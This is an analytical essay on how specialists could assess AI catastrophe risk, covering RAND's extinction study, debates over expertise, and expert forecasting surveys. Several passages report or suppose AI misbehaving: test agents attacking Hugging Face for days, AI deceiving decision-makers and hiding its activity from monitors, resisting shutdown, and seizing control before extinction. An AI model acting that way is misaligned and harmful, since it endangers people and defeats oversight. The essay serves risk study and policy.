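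The limit on the number of willing attackers changes the most when AI acts on its own. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he would bet against biological attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible, but he worries that small chances add up "across millions of people and a few years". Chances do not add up this way across copies of one model, because the copies tend to act alike. An assessor would have to judge that one model instead of estimating how many people are willing to attack.

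Lack of knowledge will probably be the first limit to disappear. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes Amodei's fear that AI will raise a "disturbed loner" to the level of a "PhD virologist". A model that could do this would need most of that expertise itself.

An AI system acting on its own would also need people to do the laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, beginners with AI advice completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than beginners without it, and an AI system that hired beginners would face the same problem. It might instead hire experienced technicians, or split the work into orders from laboratories that don't know its purpose. Biosecurity specialists are the right people to judge how easily a laboratory would be deceived this way.

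Righetti expected most human attackers to give up within a year. Software doesn't get bored, and OpenAI's agents continued their attack on Hugging Face for days. But some of the agents refused to take part, so an AI system could not necessarily rely on its own copies, and any people it hired could go to the police.

An AI system cannot catch a disease, but it needs people to run power stations and replace broken chips. Until machines can do that work, an epidemic that killed nearly everyone would eventually stop the system that caused it. This dependence on people would restrain only a system that takes such consequences into account, and it is not safe to assume that a system will.

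The table may make an AI system look freer than it is, because it leaves out what organizations do before they trust one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they let a similar system make important decisions. The AI Futures Project thinks this describes careful buyers such as hospitals, while the most aggressive users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites the chatbot Grok, which declared itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. Grok's developer briefly took it down before restoring it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

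The incidents of 2026 partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since the bad behavior appeared in testing and the companies stopped the tests. But the tests themselves harmed outside organizations, so testing a system before trusting it is not always safe.

Removing every human limit would make an attempt more likely to succeed, but it would not show that an AI system would make one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt by an AI system would succeed 20 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a person. If the chance that the AI system makes an attempt in a given year is one in 10,000, the yearly risk is 0.002 percent. If it is one in ten, the risk is 2 percent. The difference in success rates, which the specialist can assess, changes the risk twentyfold, but the chance of an attempt, about which the specialist knows little, changes it a thousandfold.

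### A risk that belongs to no field

Suppose three panels report to a minister on the yearly chance that AI contributes to a catastrophe in their field. The biosecurity panel estimates 0.5 percent, the cybersecurity panel 1 percent and the nuclear panel 0.1 percent, counting only attacks by people. The minister adds these up to 1.6 percent and assumes nothing is missing, because each panel was thorough. The total leaves out AI acting on its own, though no panel thought that risk was zero.

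The people who assess this risk are mostly AI researchers. If the specialists don't assess it too, people who know little about viruses or missiles will judge the parts of the scenario that involve them.

A more serious reply is that a bad estimate can mislead a minister as much as silence can. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling readers that there is an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would believe this without evidence, but people tend to trust probabilities about AI because probabilities usually come from a sound method. If a biosecurity panel added a guess about loss of control to a careful estimate of terrorism, readers would trust the guess more because of the estimate.

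Narayanan and Kapoor later defined a risk as speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, because no measurement could tell us whether a war will break out.

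The AI Futures Project concedes that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but considers this a difference of degree. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. The group's view seems right. Nuclear specialists in particular should not be put off assessing AI catastrophe by this kind of uncertainty alone, because they already work on a danger with few precedents and widely varying estimates.

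The group also warns against assuming that an uncertain danger is harmless, using the coronavirus as an example. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the growth in cases, while the other expected the world to go on much as usual, even if it could not say exactly why. The second camp was badly wrong. The example favours the group's argument a little, since many alarming extrapolations come to nothing, and the group itself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. Still, a minister who takes specialists' silence to mean "no risk" makes the same mistake as the second camp.

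A one-line note that the figure covers only human attackers would prevent much of the harm from saying nothing about AI acting on its own, without adding a number that anyone could misuse.

### AI researchers outside their own field

Unlike specialists, AI researchers sometimes comment on risks outside their own field. According to Axios, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about", though he trained in biophysics, so he is a less clear case than most. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours describes, 73 percent had substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Few of them can have known much about engineering viruses. The answers don't show whether they thought this was likely or just very bad if it happened.

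If AI researchers may speak about epidemics, it seems odd to bar biosecurity specialists from speaking about AI. An obvious objection is that both groups are guilty of epistemic trespassing, or making judgments outside their expertise, and both should stop, since a virologist's mistakes about AI training can do harm even if programmers have also made mistakes about viruses.

But stopping both groups would leave nobody to assess a pandemic caused by an AI system. The comparison better supports having each group check the other's work. If an AI researcher's scenario includes the step "the system then orders a virus from a laboratory", a biosecurity specialist can say what the laboratory would ask for and where the order would probably fail. The AI researcher can say what current models do if the specialist replies that "a chatbot couldn't plan that".

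### Is anyone an expert on autonomous AI risk?

People who tell virologists to leave the question to the experts usually mean AI researchers. Field (2025) asked AI researchers how familiar they were with the basic concepts of AI safety in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with each concept from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

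| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
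| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

(The abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The results give 21 percent as the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

The respondents fell roughly into two camps. One saw future AI as a tool people can control and turn off, and the other saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. People who knew less about AI safety were more likely to see AI as a tool. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

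The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Field had respondents read a short passage, for most of them a warning about AI or other technology, and it barely changed their views. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, the passage might have had a larger effect, though five minutes of reading may be too little to make a difference.

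Respondents may also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", yet 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. More than 40 percent were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning. The response rate was about 10 percent, so the sample may not represent AI researchers in general. Most of the safety researchers in it came from the fellowship program through which Field ran the survey.

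Even so, the survey suggests that AI researchers are not necessarily experts on autonomous AI risk. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy, who compares assuming that they are to assuming that every software developer is an expert on cybersecurity. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus...*, argues that technical researchers are "in the business of making progress locally", which is different work from forecasting what AI will do to the world. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew the safety concepts much better than the others but knew slightly less about machine learning.

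A track record cannot identify the experts either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are perfect except that one never gives a probability below 1 percent. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling them apart under a common scoring rule. Someone who routinely puts one-in-a-million dangers at one in a hundred could therefore seem an excellent forecaster throughout their life.

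Some people are experts on parts of the question, such as how training changes a model's behavior, how to contain an untrusted program or how a virus spreads, but nobody has demonstrated expertise in all of it. If a biosecurity specialist defers to AI researchers on how likely AI is to cause an epidemic, the specialist is deferring to people who also lack some of the relevant knowledge.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. In an online supplement, *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they call the disagreement among AI scientists a sign of an immature field. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn about superintelligence and Yann LeCun dismisses the warnings. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares write,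 practically every scientist in the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI can become powerful while the science behind it remains primitive, because developers train systems without understanding how they work inside. An immature science is usually more reassuring. Physicists, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb while they still disagreed about the nature of matter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement among experts doesn't prove their own view, but they think it should worry people.

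Their comparison with the Manhattan Project is not quite fair. Those scientists would have agreed that a nuclear war would be terrible, but that is a judgment about severity, and AI scientists disagree mostly about probability. Forecasters still disagree about the probability of nuclear war too, eighty years after the first bomb. But the general point about immaturity is sound, and the literature supports it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that critics have mostly made their case in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it systematically, so an outsider cannot judge the debate by counting papers on each side.

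Narayanan and Kapoor instead see two worldviews behind this disagreement that evidence is unlikely to reconcile, and they do not expect "experts" to reach consensus. They therefore argue that governments should adopt measures that help whichever side is right, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, rather than wait for the field to mature. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity and the internet did, because organizations take time to adapt, and they expect people to remain in control. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that an effect can arrive gradually at first without being continuous with past technologies.

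Specialists can help whichever side is right about the pace. If AI is a normal technology, most of the protection comes from people who already run networks, screen DNA orders and regulate power plants. Those people also know which of their defenses assume a human opponent, which will be useful if AI is not a normal technology.

### Learning to question another field

A specialist can go further without becoming an AI researcher. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, describe an intermediate state called interactional expertise, a term that first appeared in print in their 2002 paper *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. After long immersion in the conversation of a field's practitioners, a person with interactional expertise can talk about the field as they do but can't do their work. The ability to do the work is called contributory expertise.

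Collins acquired it himself by spending years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, which was building detectors four kilometers long. Barish said that a 40-meter prototype had already reduced noise far enough that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a way of increasing the light in the detector that the large version would need. It had not. Collins then asked whether there could be noise that depended on the setup. "Of course," said Barish, though he regarded it as a technical nuisance and not a fundamental obstacle.

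Collins could not have built the detector or calculated its noise, but he found an untested assumption. A biosecurity specialist who knew AI evaluation equally well could do the same without knowing how to train a model. For example, the specialist could ask whether the testers who found that a model couldn't plan laboratory work gave it the tools that customers have, or whether the safeguards stopped only weaker models than the one now in use. The answers could change an assessment a good deal.

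Such a specialist could also press AI researchers to report their doubts differently. Collins imagined a case in which gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines. Doubts that physicists could safely ignore when planning their next experiment might then matter to a health ministry. People with interactional expertise could draw attention to those doubts, though the physicists would still decide whether they had detected anything.

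A specialist with interactional expertise would not normally be entitled to overrule an AI researcher on a technical point, or to give an independent estimate of a model's propensity to do harm. Collins accepted that the judgment about LIGO's noise was still Barish's to make, because Barish had to act on it and answer for it.

Interactional expertise is also slow to acquire. Collins spent nearly a decade immersed in the field before he passed a test in which judges compared his answers with a physicist's, and the organizers banned mathematical questions. Collins and Evans warn against a "lite" version that would count anyone with strong views and some reading. Their example is parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism. The parents had a great deal at stake and knew their children well, but neither gave them a way to tell which papers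 researchers took seriously. A virologist who spent a weekend reading about AI safety would be in a similar position. *On interactional expertise*, a philosophical critique, argues that Collins stretches the category too far by including activists, critics and journalists.

AI presents two further difficulties. A specialist who spends two years among people worried about AI may come away with different judgments from one who spends them among skeptics, whereas Collins joined a community that largely agreed on which results were credible. A specialist's knowledge also goes out of date. Collins and Evans mention the biologists Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, whose outdated expertise contributed to the South African government's decision to withhold HIV drugs from pregnant women. A specialist who learned about AI from the chatbots of 2023 would already be far behind.

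## A test case: RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from dangers that other fields already understand, rather than from AI research, and asked whether an AI system could use them to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, is a physical scientist who studies technology policy for homeland security and the armed forces. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes the team as a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, and admits that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than "AI doom".

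### A hypothesis that one scenario could overturn

The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. A single convincing scenario would disprove the hypothesis, so they looked for one.

This is a good way for skeptics to work, because it makes them build the best case against their own view. But because of the word "conclusively", a scenario that would only probably work does not refute the hypothesis. And a scenario may exist even if three people search and find none.

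The RAND team counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so the collapse of society was not enough. They assessed whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, and left out the chance that it would try, which is the part of the question that people outside AI are worst placed to answer. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent, but Vermeer doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers.

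The RAND researchers chose nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate because people commonly regard all three as threats to human existence. For each, they worked out what it would physically take to kill everyone, and then what an AI system would have to do to bring that about.

### Nuclear weapons

The team considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length. A government could deliberately give AI models a part in launch decisions. An AI system could deceive the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda that makes a strike seem necessary or with false technical data. It could also take control of the weapons through computer networks if future safeguards were weak. The team judged that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a launch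 "at present". ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) repeats that qualification.

But their conclusion about extinction doesn't depend on those safeguards. Vermeer supposes that an AI system somehow launches all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if they exploded over the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would most likely survive, whether a person or an AI started the war.

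The comparison with the dinosaurs is weaker than it sounds, because less ash might also be enough. Some scientists who study nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, take extinction more seriously. Brian Toon and Alan Robock compare the dinosaurs' extinction to a possible human one in their book *Earth in Flames*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) discusses. In October 2026, a study in *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as extinction threats this century, though unlikely ones, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

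*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on very rapid technological progress, is closer to RAND's view. It says a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with arsenals many times larger. Arsenals could grow that much, since the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. RAND's finding is about the weapons that exist now, and it would change if an AI system helped to build more.

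### Pathogens and greenhouse gases

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000. To bring the number down to about 8,000, it would have to kill 99.9999 percent. (Those survivors would be one person in a million, or ten in a city of ten million. Whether people so scattered could find one another is a separate question from whether there are enough of them.)

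The team nevertheless judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI system would have to reach them after the first wave, while the people who ran its power stations and data centers were also dying. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but could not rule it out.

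The RAND researchers found the climate scenario more threatening than they had expected any of the three scenarios to be. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move toward the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic that factories produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

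This is only a potential falsification because RAND's researchers could not say what AI would contribute. Chemical plants can already make such gases without AI. In the terms of a misuse assessment, the researchers had found a means of extinction but no clear uplift. An AI system could perhaps organize the production and hide its purpose from international monitors while the stockpile grew, but this is a guess about what the system could do.

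Testing the three means separately also makes extinction look harder than it might be. The authors acknowledge that a capable adversary would probably combine them. A pathogen would not need to be as deadly, for example, if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived. Even a surviving population large enough to recover might die out in the next natural disaster, because it would be much more vulnerable. This most weakens the nuclear finding, because nuclear weapons might be able to kill the last hundred thousand people even if they cannot kill all eight billion.

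### What an AI system would need

The authors concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail unless the AI system had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

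Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Extinction is less likely if it requires all four than if it requires only one, though the last three may well appear together.

The list suggests what to watch for. Control over physical systems should be the easiest to observe, because governments can find out which plants and weapons an AI system runs. It could also grow quickly. RAND researchers have warned separately that millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system. Vermeer notes that developers have already seen AI that is capable of deception. In September 2026, Axios reported that AI would still have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown before people could lose control of it. The objective of causing human extinction would be the hardest sign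 to detect, because a system with that objective would have good reason to conceal it.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND report, found no consensus on which warning signs matter most.

The requirement of an objective is the most debatable of the four. RAND's wording allows "an actor" to supply it, so the objective could belong to a person using AI as a tool. ABC News points out that people oversee the attack in the pathogen scenario. The study therefore covers some misuse risk as well as autonomous AI risk, and does not always separate them.

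Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI catastrophe requires no hostility. Part of their disagreement with RAND is only about words, because a system that set out to remove everyone who could switch it off would have the objective RAND describes without hating anybody.

The main disagreement is about whether AI could cause extinction as a side effect. The RAND study argues that nobody could overheat the planet unintentionally, because producing enough greenhouse gases would require hiding the production from people who would stop it. This is a convincing reason to think intent is necessary as long as people are still in control. But if an AI system already ran the chemical industry and nobody could overrule it, it could ruin the climate as a by-product of some other project, without needing secrecy.

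### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such dangers, disputed that assumption a month after the report came out. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that a system much cleverer than people need not limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of. It also argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone to do it, and instead show enough strength to end resistance. An AI system that had taken control this way could cause extinction later, by any method, however slow.

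The group's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The group calculates that killing about 0.01 percent of the population was enough. That figure is misleading because a German army had already invaded and was there to occupy the country. The Dutch also regained their freedom five years later, with the help of allies who had not surrendered. But the argument doesn't depend on the figure. Taking control is easier than killing everyone, and it would remove much of the protection RAND counted on, such as monitors who notice a stockpile and communities free to isolate themselves.

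A reader defended the study in a comment on the reply. The reader wrote that RAND had deliberately limited its scope to techniques that could cause extinction, and that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools. Critics who think the three means are too few should therefore name another, the reader argued. The reader also did not see how loss of control would make it any easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons.

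A member of the group answered that a ruler with full control of a population could order one part of it to kill the rest, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext. This explains how an AI system that already had control could cause extinction, but not how it would get control, which is the harder step and the one that RAND's kind of analysis could usefully test. The original reply suggests manipulating the media or stealing money to hire people, but does not establish whether either would be enough.

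*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions other possible means of extinction: mirror bacteria (organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules), beetle-sized armed drones, and self-replicating machines with no natural predators. All are speculative, and naming them is much easier than doing the arithmetic for each, as RAND did for warheads. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, has run into the same difficulty, writing that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News.

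It is fair to ask anyone who claims that extinction is likely to describe another route. It is less fair to use that demand to defend RAND's hypothesis, which covered any tools that AI might have, because three examples cannot establish a claim that broad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater later argued in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that physics and the limits of computation would constrain even a superintelligence. They are right, but the greenhouse gases that nearly overturned the original hypothesis are also physically possible.

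The two sides agreed on more than the reply's title suggests. The Observatory approved of RAND's focus on what AI could do, because a system capable of taking control would be dangerous whether it was misaligned or directed by a malicious person. It also found more concern in the full report than in Vermeer's article. The report treats two of the three nuclear routes, deception and unauthorized control, as serious risks. The commenter thought RAND had overestimated how much robots would have to improve before an AI system could use them to spread a disease.

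### Recommendations, with and without a probability

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful heat-trapping chemicals and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures follow directly from the study because they would make extinction harder for any attacker to cause. He also supports AI safety research, which he considers worthwhile even for people who doubt the extinction threat, because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

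The study gives much less support to his argument against shutting down AI development. He writes that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits, and that they should not give these up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". But people who care a great deal about the benefits might still accept a delay if they thought extinction was likely enough. The likelihood of extinction depends partly on how likely an AI system is to try to cause it, which the team deliberately did not estimate.

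### Outcomes that count as survival

Sienicki and Sienicki agree with RAND that extinction needs its own argument. A financial collapse or even a global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many different places and some would adapt. But Sienicki and Sienicki also consider two outcomes alongside extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but without any real influence over the future.

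Neither would count as extinction under RAND's test, nor would a nuclear war that killed billions, which Vermeer himself calls cataclysmic. Readers who learn only that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone could easily feel reassured about disasters that the team did not set out to assess.

RAND has examined loss of control in other work, which supports the commenter's view that the narrow scope was a choice. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues including Vermeer (2025), reported on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A month later, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considered how a government could respond to a hostile system that had already spread around the world. The options were to disable electronics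 with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or send specialized AI tools against the system. A government might have to choose among them long before anyone knew whether human survival was at stake.

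## What surveys find when specialists are asked about AI catastrophe

The RAND team did not assess how likely an AI system is to try to kill everyone. Other researchers have asked large groups of specialists to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, and the answers run from a small fraction of 1 percent to more than 60 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions rather than differences among the specialists.

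### Four surveys and their catastrophes

The oldest of four large studies is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 specialized in AI and the rest in biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate or general long-run risks. Participants gave probabilities, debated them in teams and revised them. The institute couldn't check forecasts for 2100 in time to pay participants for accuracy, so it rewarded good written reasoning and accurate predictions of other participants' answers, according to Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute.

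In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgments anonymously over several rounds. From September to November 2025, 272 people from 37 countries judged 24 AI risks, from discrimination to misalignment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth survey of a standing panel of AI experts, who answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Superforecasters and members of the public also answered.

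The fourth study, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Their careers have mostly been outside AI.

| Study | Who answered | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 2100 | Medians of 20% (experts) and 9% (superforecasters) |
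| 2022 tournament | 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters | The same, caused by AI | 2100 | Medians of 12% and 2.13% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 34 to 163 specialists for each risk | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | Averages of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | More than 10% of people die within five years, caused by AI | 2100 | Medians of 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid |
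| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median of 62% |
| National security survey, 2026 | 111 professionals | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of respondents put the chance at 5% or more |

The events differ too much for these figures to be ranked by size. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 80 times the death toll in the national security survey and 800 times the one in the Delphi study. On the 2026 panel, the same experts gave a probability 12 to 62 times as high when the threshold was lower. They gave a 62 percent chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, they gave 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid.

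Counting financial losses as well as deaths makes the threshold for catastrophe even easier to reach. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the panel's experts expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A participant in the Delphi study could reach the $100 billion threshold by adding up several years of such losses, without assuming any unusual event. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also concede that their examples of catastrophe may not be equally bad. A permanent authoritarian regime, for instance, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

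The last column of the table also mixes different kinds of number. The tournament and panel figures are medians, while the Delphi study's are averages, which tend to be higher. The 40 percent in the national security survey is a share of respondents, not the probability of a catastrophe.

Even the format of the answer can change estimates enormously. When the tournament's organizers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median was 5 percent. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 30 million. People who forecast regularly are probably less easily swayed, but nobody knows by how much.

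One comparison across studies is possible because any event that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so a consistent person must think the smaller toll at least as likely. Only 40 percent of the national security professionals put the chance of 10 million deaths by 2050 at 5 percent or more, so their median was below 5 percent. The tournament's AI experts gave a 5 percent chance of 800 million deaths by the same year. The national security professionals therefore seem to have been less worried than the AI experts, though the two groups answered four years apart and the questions were worded somewhat differently.

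### AI experts and superforecasters

The tournament's medians of 20 and 9 percent for catastrophe cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. So do its medians for human extinction by 2100, which were 6 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters. (The organizers counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.) These are the tournament's best-known results, and they are easy to mistake for estimates about AI. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, seems to make this mistake himself when he recalls 6 and 1 percent as the estimates for extinction by AI.

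Hadshar's table gives lower figures for that question, 3 percent for AI experts and 0.38 percent for superforecasters. The 12 percent for an AI catastrophe also comes from AI experts alone. Hadshar gives no separate AI figure for the biosecurity, nuclear and climate experts, so the 12 percent can't be taken as the view of specialists in general.

The medians don't show how widely opinions vary. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares estimates near the top of the range (the 95th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 5th). For extinction by nuclear war, the high estimate of yearly risk was about 5,800 times the low one. For extinction by AI, the ratio was about 490,000, even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

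The two groups had four months to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither changed the other's views much.

Part of their disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. Even with the same assumption about timing, the experts' estimate was six times as high, compared with about nine times before. (The second question did not say that AI had to be the cause, which may explain some of the rise.)

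To find out what else divided them, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, whose median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was initially 0.10 percent. The study defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The other eleven were worried experts, whose initial median was 25 percent. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, discussed it online and talked by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert spent 31. At the end, the skeptics' median was 0.12 percent and the worried experts' was 20 percent.

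The researchers considered four explanations for the gap. Poor engagement did not fit, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the gap. Participants looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. According to Karger, the skeptics saw only about a 1 percent chance of such a finding, but it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 percent.

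The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term, had more support. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in nearly every economically important area. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by around 2045, while the skeptics expected this around 2450. When the researchers asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group put the probability at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent.

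The researchers also found support for the fourth explanation, a difference in worldview. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived on their continents.

These results indicate that a skeptic's 0.12 percent is largely a judgment that the danger won't arrive this century, not that AI is safe. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

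By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The AI experts had given this result an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four such measures of progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

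The AI experts' risk estimates don't necessarily deserve more trust. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and AI really was advancing rapidly. In climate technology, experts overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. People who forecast the near future well were about as worried about 2100 as people who forecast it badly, so the early results don't show whose long-range estimates to believe.

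### Questions inside and outside a specialist's field

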